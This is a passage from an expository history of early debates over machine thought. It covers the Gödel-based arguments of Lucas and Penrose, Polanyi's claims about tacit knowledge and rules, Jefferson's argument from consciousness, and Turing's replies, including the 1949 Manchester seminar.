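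Polanyi admired Turing's 1939 paper on what happens when somebody keeps strengthening a system by adding Gödel sentences. Turing wrote that before Gödel some people had hoped to replace all of a mathematician's intuitive judgements with a finite number of rules, and he accepted that Gödel had ended this hope. So Turing and Polanyi agreed that no fixed system contains all of mathematics, but Turing did not conclude that people have an ability that machines must lack.

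### Turing's reply of 1950

In his 1950 article Turing first gave a short answer to the objection. Logicians had proved that any particular machine has limits, but it had "only been stated, without any sort of proof" that people are free of them. He did not want to dismiss the objection so lightly, because catching a machine out with the critical question gives "a certain feeling of superiority". He thought this feeling was genuine but not very important, because people often give wrong answers themselves. The questioner also triumphs only over the one machine the question was designed for, and nobody could triumph over all machines at once. For any given machine there might be a cleverer person, and then a machine cleverer than that person.

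The objection also matters little in practice for the imitation game. To ask the critical question, the interrogator would have to type out a description of a machine at least as large as the one under test. For a store of 10^9 bits, at five bits to a character, the description could be 200 million characters long, and a teleprinter sending ten characters a second would need more than seven months to send it. The human player would not know the answer either.

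Turing expected that most people who held the mathematical objection would accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion. He was less hopeful about those who objected on religious grounds or because they dreaded the consequences.

### Predicting oneself

Karl Popper, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used related reasoning in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950). He was arguing against the old idea that a sufficiently powerful calculator could predict everything in a world governed by classical physics. Popper held that even in such a world, no calculating machine could fully predict its own future, because it would need a complete and up-to-date account of its own state, and taking in that account would change the state. He compared the machine to the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who needs a year to write about the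 first day of his life and so can never catch up.

A simple case shows the difficulty. If someone asks a machine that can say only "Yes" or "No" whether its answer to this question will be "No", either answer is wrong. Yet an onlooker who knows the machine's program can easily predict its answer.

Popper's reasoning gives good grounds for doubting that anything can predict itself completely. But it does not distinguish people from machines, because a person who had to answer the same question with "Yes" or "No" would also be wrong.

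### Gödel's either-or

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. The lecture was not published until 1995, so it played no part in the British debate. *The Limits of Human Mathematics* (Salmon 2001) quotes the main passages.

Gödel said that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them. The problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions of equations. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but Gödel's problems are far more complicated.

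The argument starts by supposing that some machine can prove exactly the statements that people could ever prove, and that people prove only truths. The machine is then consistent, and the statement that it is consistent can be translated into a statement about numbers. By the second theorem, the machine cannot prove this statement. People cannot prove it either, since they can prove only what the machine can, so there is a mathematical truth that they can never prove. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that such a machine exists.

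Gödel allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that the machine's rules were correct, though they might gather good evidence by trying many cases. They might even understand completely how the brain works as a physical object, but they could not prove that it always leads to correct results.

So the theorem is compatible with Turing's view, provided that there are problems nobody can solve. Hao Wang, who wrote the theorem-proving programs of 1958, later reported that Gödel did not believe in unsolvable problems and therefore thought that the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel was convinced of this but had no proof. The American logician George Boolos doubted even that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are unsolvable, because he found it unclear what it means for a mind to be "equivalent"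 to a machine. Salmon thinks one can repair the argument.

### Lucas

Others were bolder. In 1958 Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman (not the Manchester Newman) wrote in their popular book *Gödel's Proof* that the theorem shows the human mind to be far subtler than any machine yet envisaged. J. R. Lucas set out the whole argument, with replies to objections, in a paper he read to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959 and published in 1961. *Minds, Machines and Gödel* begins, "Gödel's Theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false." Looking back, Lucas (2003) explained that he had written the paper in the wake of Turing's article, to show that minds are not Turing machines.

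Lucas argued that a machine must be something definite, with a finite number of parts and so a finite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. With enough paper and patience, somebody could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, and any run of the machine would then correspond to a formal proof. He allowed the machine to choose at random between permitted steps, since that does not change what it can prove. Lucas called the Gödel sentence of the resulting system the machine's "Achilles' heel". He granted that a machine could imitate any single piece of human behaviour and outdo people at many things, but denied that one machine could imitate all human behaviour.

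Lucas thought that Turing had missed the point. He was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better, and he thought one difference was enough, however trivial. Nor did he need to beat all machines at once. He described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist (someone who thinks that the mind is a machine) moves first by putting forward a definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas finds the new Gödel sentence. Even if the mechanist builds in Newman's rule, so that the machine goes on adding Gödel sentences for ever, the improved machine is still a definite machine and has a Gödel sentence that the rule never adds.

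For any machine that somebody describes to him completely and that he knows to be consistent, Lucas can find a truth that the machine cannot prove. This does not rule out that the mind is a machine. The mechanist can hold that it is one without being able to say which. The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this point in 1967. A person's own program might be so complicated that nobody could recognise it as theirs or work out its Gödel sentence.

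It is also doubtful that every reasoning machine is equivalent to a formal system. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine chooses its axioms by rule, the rules define a larger system to which Gödel's method applies, but this is not true in general.

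Suppose a machine has to say whether another machine will ever answer "Yes". It first answers "No" and runs a copy of the other machine, then changes its answer to "Yes" if the copy ever answers "Yes". Its final answer is always correct, but there is no general way to tell whether a "No" is final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold worked out the theory of such machines in 1965. A proof in a formal system is final once found, but no formal system can prove all the answers on which this machine settles. Lucas could reply that the machine never *knows* its answers, but since mathematicians may also find mistakes in their proofs, it is not obvious that they know theirs.

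C. H. Whiteley, another British philosopher, answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it. If a machine's inability to prove its Gödel sentence shows that it is not a mind, Lucas's inability to assert Whiteley's sentence seems to show that he lacks something other people have.

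Towards the end of the paper Lucas took up Turing's comparison of a mind to an atomic pile and conceded that a sufficiently complicated machine might become unpredictable and start to have "a mind of its own". It might even answer its Gödel question correctly. But then, he said, it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". Its makers would have created a mind out of valves and relays, which would be a new way of bringing minds into the world. Lucas's conclusion therefore rules out only a thinking artefact that works entirely by fixed and consistent rules, and he admitted that this was becoming a matter of what people mean by "machine".

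### Knowing that the system is consistent

Hilary Putnam, then a young philosopher at Princeton, had heard Lucas's argument in conversation before Lucas published it. In "Minds and Machines" (1960) he attacked the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. A person can prove only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. As Salmon explains, the system can prove this too, so the person has no advantage over the machine without knowing that the system is consistent.

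People often do know that a simple system is free of contradictions. But the argument needs a system that contains every piece of mathematics a person could ever prove, and nobody knows how to show that a system of this size is free of contradictions. There is also some historical reason for caution. Around 1900 it seemed evident that for every property there is a set of all the things that have it. Bertrand Russell then showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

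Lucas gave several reasons for thinking that people are not inconsistent machines. In an inconsistent system one can prove anything. From "it is raining" one may infer "it is raining or the moon is cheese", and adding "it is not raining" gives "the moon is cheese". People do not assert everything. Lucas remarked that women and politicians certainly were inconsistent, and that even other men sometimes contradicted themselves, but he put human contradictions down to mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. He thought a machine with a rule for refusing any argument that led it into contradiction would merely be stonewalling. Finally, he argued that although a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, people may conclude by informal argument that they are consistent, and in any case have to assume it in order to think.

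These are sensible reasons for trusting one's own thinking, but the argument needs more. An inconsistency can go unnoticed for years without making people say absurd things, as the one in set theory did. An assumption that people have to make may still be false. Lucas also accepts informal confidence from the person while demanding a proof from the machine, which goes against Turing's 1947 request for fair play for machines. A machine could also act on an unproved belief that its reasoning is sound, and withdraw statements that turn out to conflict.

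### How the argument stands now

Most logicians think the argument fails, usually for Putnam's reason. Salmon calls the mistake Putnam exposed "apparently fatal". The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. The second book gives a new version, which assumes that some formal system captures all of a person's reasoning and that the person knows their own reasoning is sound, and derives a contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the second assumption the weakest step and argued that it leads to a contradiction by itself.

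The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only eleven years later. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that his argument depends only on the truths they regard as unassailable. McDermott found "unassailable" too vague to support the argument.

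Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, still asks whether the theorems show that the mind has mathematical abilities no machine shares. Nobody has found a way to get a definite yes from the theorems alone. Gödel's either-or remains, and to get from it to the superiority of the mind, one would have to show that people can solve every mathematical problem.

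## The argument that human judgement cannot be written as rules

Michael Polanyi used Gödel's theorem to argue against thinking machines, but he also made an argument that needs no mathematics. He argued that somebody has to apply every rule, and that knowing how to apply a rule is not another rule. He concluded that people can specify a machine completely but cannot specify a mind.

### Judges and rules

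Polanyi made this argument in his notes for the Manchester discussion. He assumed that a computer can do only what a formal system can do, whereas people constantly follow rules that they cannot apply by any exact test. His example was the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to remove judges' discretion by binding them to a strict application of the legal code. The attempts failed, and systems of interpretation grew up around the codes, because no code can specify how it applies to every case.

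In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is not clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Somebody could add a definition, perhaps that a vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person, but the park keeper would then have to interpret the definition to decide about prams and wheelchairs.

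Polanyi took the general point from Immanuel Kant, who argued that rules for applying rules would themselves need applying, so at some stage a person has to use judgement. Kant called judgement a talent that "cannot be taught, but must be practised". Polanyi added that nobody can build an unteachable ability into a machine. He thought scientists use the same faculty to decide which conclusions from experience to accept, since no formal test can settle the question.

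Kant's reasoning is hard to fault, but Polanyi's addition is weaker because he assumed that a machine can have an ability only if somebody has first written it down as rules. Turing had already described machines that would learn by practice under a teacher, and Kant's phrase fits them quite well.

The notes also use a theorem of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, that no consistent formal language can contain a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences. Polanyi held that minds are not limited in this way, because people can always ask whether what they have just said is true. A reader wrote beside this, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum, who published the notes, thinks the handwriting could be Turing's. The reader had a point, because English speakers can say "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Being able to talk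 about truth in this way therefore leads to contradictions.

### What a symbol means

Polanyi's article "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics" (1951), only three pages long, turned from rules to symbols. As Mullins (2023) explains in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, Polanyi argued that a formal system works only with "unformalised supplements" from the person who uses it. He described them more fully in a Chicago lecture of 1954. According to Polanyi, in *Rules of Rightness*, the user has to do at least three things that the system's rules cannot do:

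- recognise a mark as the same symbol each time it appears, and know its proper use;
- understand the axioms as saying something about something;
- accept that a series of marks amounts to a proof, which it does not unless it convinces somebody.

Polanyi compared a fully formal system to a clown who sets up a locked gate in the middle of a circus ring, unlocks it, walks through and locks it behind him, when he could have walked round it. He accepted that logicians can formalise any one informal act, but only by relying on new informal acts. Trying to remove them all reminded him of a Hungarian transport minister who heard that the last carriage of a train sways, and ordered the railways to detach the last carriage from every train.

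On this view, a computer works only as the middle part of a system, between a mind and the things the mind refers to. A person can calculate with or without a machine, but strictly speaking a machine does not calculate if nobody reads its symbols. Mays made a similar point about a logic machine's "meaningless array of marks", but Polanyi also applied it to neurology. A scientist with a complete mechanical model of somebody's brain would still have to understand the model, and would be using powers that the model lacked.

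Polanyi brought these ideas together in his main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He wrote that a machine can play a routine game of chess, as far as people can specify the rules of the art, and that it may even include a random element such as a coin toss. But "no unspecifiable skill or connoisseurship can be fed into a machine", he argued. (A connoisseur is someone with a trained eye or palate, such as a wine taster.) He also accepted that a robot might one day imitate thought and feeling well enough to deceive everybody. He held that it would still not think, because no amount of experience could show that two things "known from the start to be different in their nature" were the same. No success by a machine could therefore have counted against his view, which assumed the difference in nature that was in dispute.

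### The Manchester seminar

Polanyi wrote his notes for a discussion in the university's philosophy seminar on 27 October 1949, organised by Dorothy Emmet, a philosophy professor. Those present included the mathematicians Turing, Newman, Maurice Bartlett and Bernhard Neumann; Polanyi and Mays; the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson; and J. Z. Young, a zoologist who studied memory in octopuses. A member of the philosophy department took notes, which fill five typed pages. They are a rough draft, so the wording is mostly the note-taker's. Hodges says in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine* that the meeting helped stimulate Turing's 1950 article.

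Newman began with his reply to Polanyi about Gödel. Jefferson would admit that breathing is mechanical, but not that "Mind" is. Emmet then raised the analogy between machines and brains, the physiology, and whether there is any limit to the kind of operation a machine can do. Somebody asked whether a machine can be given a purpose. Turing thought it could, and defined purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". Many years later Mays objected that such a device has a purpose only because a person has programmed one into it.

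During the evening's discussion, Turing remarked that a machine that runs into a contradiction can go back and look at what led to it. Jefferson thought this was an argument against the machine, and asked whether human beings do this. Turing replied that mathematicians do.

Polanyi had distinguished between following rules mechanically, without knowing anything about them, and following rules that one knows. Turing responded with the example of adding on a blackboard. A person can work consciously towards the answer or do the sum by habit, and in either case the nerves are working unconsciously. He said that these were different things and should be kept separate. Polanyi thought Turing was suggesting that somebody could eventually specify how symbols get their meaning, and objected that a machine can be fully specified but a mind cannot.

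Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that people are in the same position with the brain, so their failure to specify the mind did not show that it was unspecifiable.

Polanyi answered that one cannot decide logical problems by empirical methods. He meant that his claim was a logical one, not a forecast about what brain research would fail to discover. He argued that any specification of the mind uses terms that somebody has to understand, and that understanding is not part of the specification. Turing felt this meant that "my mind as I know it" could not be compared to a machine. Polanyi said that to accept someone as a person is to accept that they have functions nobody has specified. A speaker whose name the note-taker missed then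 asked for an explanation of the remark about undiscoverable programs, but the discussion returned to memory and the minutes record no explanation.

Turing and Polanyi were partly arguing about different things. Mays, looking back, thought that Turing identified the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi's claim was about the mind alone. The two men seem to have stayed on good terms, and Polanyi sent Turing a 1950 paper on scientific belief with "best thanks". Some historians think their debate helped lead Turing to replace chess with conversation as a test.

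### Both lights at once

Turing gave a fuller answer in his article of October 1950, under the heading "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour". He did not mention Polanyi there. The argument begins with the claim that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. A driver might have the rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights come on together, the driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but this may cause a further difficulty later. If the lights have stuck for good, for example, the driver cannot wait for ever. Turing agreed that it was impossible to provide for every eventuality, even those that arise from traffic lights.

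He did not agree that people therefore cannot be machines. He feared that he would "hardly do it justice", but he thought the reasoning went roughly like this:

1. If each man had a definite set of rules of conduct by which he regulated his life, he would be no better than a machine.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So men cannot be machines.

The conclusion does not follow. If it rained last night, the pitch is wet, but if it did not rain, the pitch may still be wet because the groundsman watered it. Likewise, a man without rules of conduct might be a machine of some other kind. Turing called the fault an "undistributed middle", which logic textbooks would now call denying the antecedent.

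Turing suspected that people overlooked the fault because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and it holds whether or not the person is aware of it.

The argument becomes valid if it is about laws of behaviour. Turing accepted that anything completely governed by such laws is some sort of machine, and that any machine of that sort obeys laws of behaviour. So if there were no complete laws of human behaviour, people would not be machines. But the claim that no such laws exist lacks support. Everybody can see that there is no complete book of rules for drivers, whereas only scientific observation could find laws of behaviour, and Turing knew of no circumstances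 in which a scientist could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

Polanyi had made a similar point at the seminar, complaining that Turing was confusing the rules of a logical system with the rules that determine people's behaviour. A year later Turing used much the same distinction against the critics of machines.

### A program nobody could predict

To show that a failed search for rules proves little, Turing described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

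If the units are bits, a teleprinter could type out the whole program in 200 characters, about three lines. But an observer could not try every number, because there are about 10^16 of them and, at two seconds each, they would take more than 600 million years. In the thousand years Turing allowed, the observer could try about 16 billion numbers, or one in every 630,000.

An observer would have to find a pattern instead. Each sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so twenty replies carry more information than the program contains and could be enough to identify it. But finding it is hard, because 1,000 bits can make up about 10^301 different programs, and nobody can test them all.

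People can work out how some machines operate from their output alone. In 1942 the codebreaker Bill Tutte and his colleagues deduced the structure of a German cipher machine they had never seen by studying its messages. Turing knew codebreaking well, and presumably wrote a program designed to defeat such methods. He published neither the program nor a proof that it was unpredictable. Cryptographers now protect bank payments with functions that work on the same principle. They have not proved these functions unpredictable either, and rely on a long record of failed attacks.

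Turing's example supports his point. If an observer can study a three-line program's replies for a thousand years without working out its rules, psychologists' failure to find complete laws of human behaviour is very weak evidence that there are none, though the example is no evidence that such laws exist. The comparison with the brain is also imperfect, because Turing's observer sees only questions and answers, while an anatomist can open the skull. Polanyi could have replied that the program was fully specifiable all along, since Turing had written it. Turing would have agreed, because his point was that a thing may have a complete specification that an outside observer cannot find.

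### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, published *The Concept of Mind* in the same year as the seminar. In it he distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A boy may learn chess by watching others play, without hearing any rules, and someone who can recite every rule may play badly.

Ryle attacked the belief that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then obeying it, and wrote that "efficient practice precedes the theory of it." He argued that people can consult rules well or stupidly, since they may pick the wrong rule or apply it at the wrong moment. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could ever begin.

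This is Kant's point about judgement, but Ryle used it to argue against the idea that a hidden mind directs the body, whereas Polanyi thought that the unstated part was the mind. Ryle did not think that people were machines either. But his reasoning is not an argument against thinking machines, because a computer must also carry out some steps without a further rule. When the Manchester machine reached the code for addition, its circuits added the numbers without any further instruction for interpreting the code.

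Polanyi's best-known example of knowing how is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) begins *Tacit Knowing* with "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and adds that a cyclist may have no idea, or a completely wrong one, of how he keeps his balance. *Personal Knowledge* gives the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist leaning over by five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at five metres a second and about 116 metres at ten.

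Polanyi argued that the formula for balancing a bicycle is no use to a learner, who has to adjust the handlebars long before he could finish the calculation. That is true of people, but a machine could do the calculation in time. The example therefore supports Polanyi's opponents, since an engineer can specify a skill that the rider cannot. In Turing's terms, the formula is a law of behaviour but not a rule of conduct.

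Other skills have no known formula. *Knowing your robot* (Héder, 2026) retells Polanyi's story of a radiology class whose professor could not state exactly what students should look for in an X-ray of the lungs. They learned by looking at many X-rays with him. According to Lowney (2026) in *The Rise of the Machine*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus similarly argued that computers would never drive cars because nobody can write the skill out as explicit instructions.

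Computers now read X-rays and drive taxis. Engineers achieved this without finding the missing rules, by using neural networks, which adjust millions of numbers as they work through examples, much as Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights. Lowney, in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy* (2026), sees a strong similarity between such systems and the kind of knowledge that Polanyi described, though he still separates living things from mechanical ones. Héder notes that Polanyi did not use different words for "can" and "know how to", and neither does his native Hungarian. Someone who uses the same words for both will find it hard to deny that a robot that can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one.

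Polanyi's claim that nobody can feed an unspecifiable skill into a machine fails whether or not the numbers in a network count as a complete specification of the skill. If they do, as a defender of Polanyi might say, the skill was specifiable after all. If they do not, because nobody can read the skill from them, then a machine can have an unspecifiable skill.

### Did Turing answer Polanyi?

Turing refuted the argument that since people cannot state their rules, they are not machines. Polanyi actually made this argument, reasoning from Kant that a faculty nobody can teach cannot be built into a machine. Machines that learn have since confirmed Turing's answer.

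But Polanyi's argument about meaning does not depend on whether anyone can find the rules, and Turing does not discuss it in his section on informality. Polanyi would have said that even if scientists had every law of behaviour, somebody would still have to understand those laws. Turing could have replied that this objection was really about consciousness, which he dealt with separately.

Polanyi's argument does not show that understanding is anything other than the working of a mechanism. Suppose that two scientists each have a complete and correct mechanical model of the other's brain. Each must use their own understanding to read the model, and neither can replace that understanding with the model. Polanyi was right that nobody can do without their own understanding, but both models may still be correct. In the 1954 lecture he defined the mind as what directs "an irreducible residue of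 unformalized operations", which immediately implies that no machine can represent it, but Turing had no reason to accept that definition.

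## The argument from consciousness and feeling

While Polanyi asked who would understand a machine's symbols, Geoffrey Jefferson, the Manchester neurosurgeon, asked whether the machine would feel anything. He gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June 1949, and the *British Medical Journal* printed it on 25 June. In 1950 Turing quoted a passage from it to introduce what he called the argument from consciousness.

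### The Lister Oration

Jefferson had learned about computers from F. C. Williams, whose team built the Baby, and from Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which he called an "entertaining book". He granted that most of the builders claimed only an analogy between their machines and the brain, but he spoke out because he feared that less well-informed people would "go to great lengths of fantasy" (quoted in Gonçalves 2020, *Machines will think*).

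He was not defending an immaterial soul. According to Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, Jefferson thought that minds were physical, and he offered the lecture as a rejection of René Descartes's division between mind and brain. But he agreed with Descartes about how to tell people from machines. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved just like people, and gave two ways to catch them out:

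- A machine might utter words. It might even ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out in pain if you touched it in another. But it could not give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as the dullest person can.
- A machine might do some things better than people, but it would fail at others, because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, whereas reason works in every kind of situation.

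The digital computer had already undermined Descartes's reasoning about parts, since it needs only a new program for a new task. Jefferson also expected machines to fail because he was "quite sure" that physicists greatly underestimated the variety, flexibility and complexity of the nervous system. He thought that conceptual thinking depends on speech, where he saw a "sudden and mysterious leap from the highest animal to man".

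He thought that nobody could explain an animal or a person from the nervous system alone, because glands also affect behaviour and emotion affects thought. Sex hormones, he said, produce peculiarities of behaviour "often as inexplicable as they are impressive". He gave the example of a mechanical tortoise, of the kind the physiologist Grey Walter had proposed, which would avoid bright light, cold and damp, and seem to be frightened by loud noises. A good demonstrator might convince credulous people that it was a real tortoise, but "another tortoise would quickly find it a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

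The joke is good but has little to do with feeling, because a tortoise cannot inspect another tortoise's feelings. It would reject the machine for moving, smelling or responding wrongly, and an engineer might fix all of those faults.

The effect of a hormone on behaviour is also fairly easy to imitate. Suppose the mechanical tortoise normally retreats from any light stronger than 50. Its program could keep a number that rises by 10 at each loud bang and falls by 1 every second, and subtract that number from the threshold of 50. After two bangs the tortoise would retreat from a light of strength 35, which it normally ignores, and twenty seconds later it would ignore that light again. The same number could also alter its response to cold, damp and noise, much as a hormone affects many kinds of behaviour for a time. Jefferson could still have said that the tortoise was not frightened, but that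 is a separate objection.

He made that objection in the lecture's best-known passage. He allowed that a machine might solve problems in logic, but argued that nobody could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a concerto or a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by a chance arrangement of symbols, and knew that it had written it. No mechanism, he said, could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, be warmed by flattery or be charmed by sex. It could only "artificially signal" such things, which he called "an easy contrivance". An engineer could, for example, fit a lamp marked "grief" that came on whenever a valve failed, but nobody would think the machine was grieving.

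### Three claims

Jefferson was making three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Machines will not be able to converse or write poetry as people do.
- A machine that did these things without feeling anything would not be thinking.
- No machine can feel.

The claim about conversation and poetry is a forecast, and it has turned out to be wrong. Language models now write sonnets on request and answer questions about them sensibly. That outcome was far from obvious in 1949, when no program could hold a conversation.

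Whether thinking requires feeling depends partly on what we count as thinking, so building a better machine could not settle the question. If feeling is necessary, a human computer who adds up a column of figures without emotion is not thinking. Jefferson could have replied that he was asking what would make a machine equal to a brain, and that a brain does much more than add.

Geoffrey Jefferson gave the least support for his claim that no machine can feel. Since he held that minds are physical, he had to accept that some physical things feel, so he needed to name something that nerves and glands have and that valves and wires must lack. Hormones are an obvious candidate, but he did not show that only a hormone can produce a feeling. He also said that the brain, however well machines might mimic it, "remains itself and is unique in nature", but many other things are unique too.

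Abramson finds Jefferson inconsistent for endorsing Descartes's view that machines would fail at speech and then allowing, in the sonnet passage, that a machine might succeed and still lack feeling. A kinder reading is that Jefferson expected machines to fail but thought that success would prove nothing. On that reading, though, his remarks about speech and the complexity of nerves are irrelevant to whether machines can think, and his case depends entirely on feeling.

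### "Calculus to sonnet"

*The Times* reported the lecture on 10 June under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked Manchester for a reply. Max Newman, who directed the computing laboratory, was flying back from Belfast, so Turing replied instead. The newspaper printed his answer the next day under the headline "Calculus to sonnet".

Turing told the reporter that the machine was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why it should not enter any field the human intellect covers and in time "compete on equal terms". He would not draw the line even at sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". He added that the university wanted to find out how far a machine could think for itself.

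The joke about sonnets had a serious side. Readers enjoy a sonnet partly because they have had experiences like the poet's, and a machine would have had few of them. Turing returned to this in his 1950 article, writing that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream matters because it makes friendship between people and machines harder.

Newman's wife, the writer Lyn Irvine, described the consequences in a letter that Gonçalves reproduces. She thought Turing "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters". A local paper rang the Newmans at midnight on the Friday. By Sunday Newman was getting gruff, and when he asked one reporter what the newspaper wanted, the answer was "Only to photograph your brain." *The Times* published a sober letter from Newman on 14 June.

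An editorial in the issue of the *British Medical Journal* that carried the lecture called it "merely bad logic" to argue from a machine that symbolises certain processes of thought to machines that fall in love, write sonnets or rule their makers. Turing had probably not meant to be taken too seriously. The journal was right about the logic, but Turing had not offered a deduction. He had said that only experience with the machine would show what it could do. Newman seemed more cautious than Turing in public, but his wife said he hoped to teach the machine to see a joke.

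The quarrel did not make Turing and Jefferson enemies. Jefferson later recalled an evening when Turing came to his house after a meeting in the philosophy department, talked until after midnight and cycled home through the winter rain. Gonçalves identifies the meeting as a second Manchester seminar, held in December 1949. Jules Bogue, an industrial chemist who was also there, wrote to a friend that a digital computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit".

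### Turing's reply

Turing owned an off-print of Jefferson's lecture and marked two passages in pencil, the one about the sonnet and Jefferson's account of Descartes on speech. Abramson found that Turing had pressed hard enough on the second to dent five pages. Only the sonnet passage appears in Turing's article, so his readers did not learn that Jefferson had also proposed a test of behaviour.

Turing took the passage as a denial that the imitation game could show anything. His reply considers the most extreme form of that view:

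1. If only felt thought counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking.
2. Somebody who was the machine could describe these feelings, but nobody else would be justified in taking any notice.
3. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind.
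4. Solipsism may be the most logical view to hold, but it makes it difficult to communicate. A will believe that A thinks and B does not, and B will believe the opposite.
5. Instead of arguing about this for ever, people usually have "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and expected him to accept the imitation game instead. Examiners already use something very like it in the oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a student really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

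Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then says that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine says it doubts he is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

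Turing did not know whether Jefferson would say that the machine was "merely artificially signalling" these answers. But if it could keep giving them, he did not think Jefferson would call it "an easy contrivance". He thought that phrase fitted something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, switched on from time to time, which could not answer questions.

Turing's imagined dialogue, in which a machine answers questions about its sonnet, is a good reply to Jefferson's demand that the machine should know what it had written, because people test that kind of knowledge by asking questions. It is a weaker reply to his demand for feeling, since a student can pass an examination on a love poem without ever having been in love. The machine's answers show knowledge of what would please a reader, but they contain no evidence that anything pleased the machine.

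Turing also thought that critics dismissed machines too easily once they knew how the machines worked. If somebody described a method by which a machine could do something it supposedly could never do, people were not impressed, because the method was bound to be mechanical and seemed to them "rather base". In a BBC discussion in January 1952, in which Jefferson also took part, Turing said that people react to brains in the same way. Once they can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. This was a difficulty for Jefferson, who thought that the mind was physical and that science could study it, because a complete account of how a poet's brain produced a sonnet would also describe a mechanism, though a complicated one.

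Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, and saw "something of a paradox" in any attempt to say where it is located. He may have had Jefferson in mind here too, since the Turing Archive's catalogue entry *AMT/B/44* lists, with the lecture, an off-print of Jefferson's September 1949 paper on where Descartes placed the soul. But Turing did not think anyone had to solve these mysteries before deciding whether a machine could play the imitation game well.

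### Mays on causes

Wolfe Mays, Jefferson's colleague at Manchester, wrote in 1952 that Turing had offered Jefferson a false choice between solipsism and the imitation game. Mays thought that the argument from consciousness has no connection with solipsism. Someone can say that people are directly aware of their own feelings, without claiming to be certain even about those, and still hold that they know about other people's feelings indirectly.

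Mays thought Jefferson was making a claim about causes. Creative people produce poetry, music and mathematics because of what they think and feel, and a machine's sonnet would be evidence of thought only if it came about in the same way. One cannot infer the cause from the result, since the sonnet might come from "a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys hammering away on typewriters". Mays remarked that the people most like digital computers were lightning calculators, who did enormous sums in their heads and were often uneducated.

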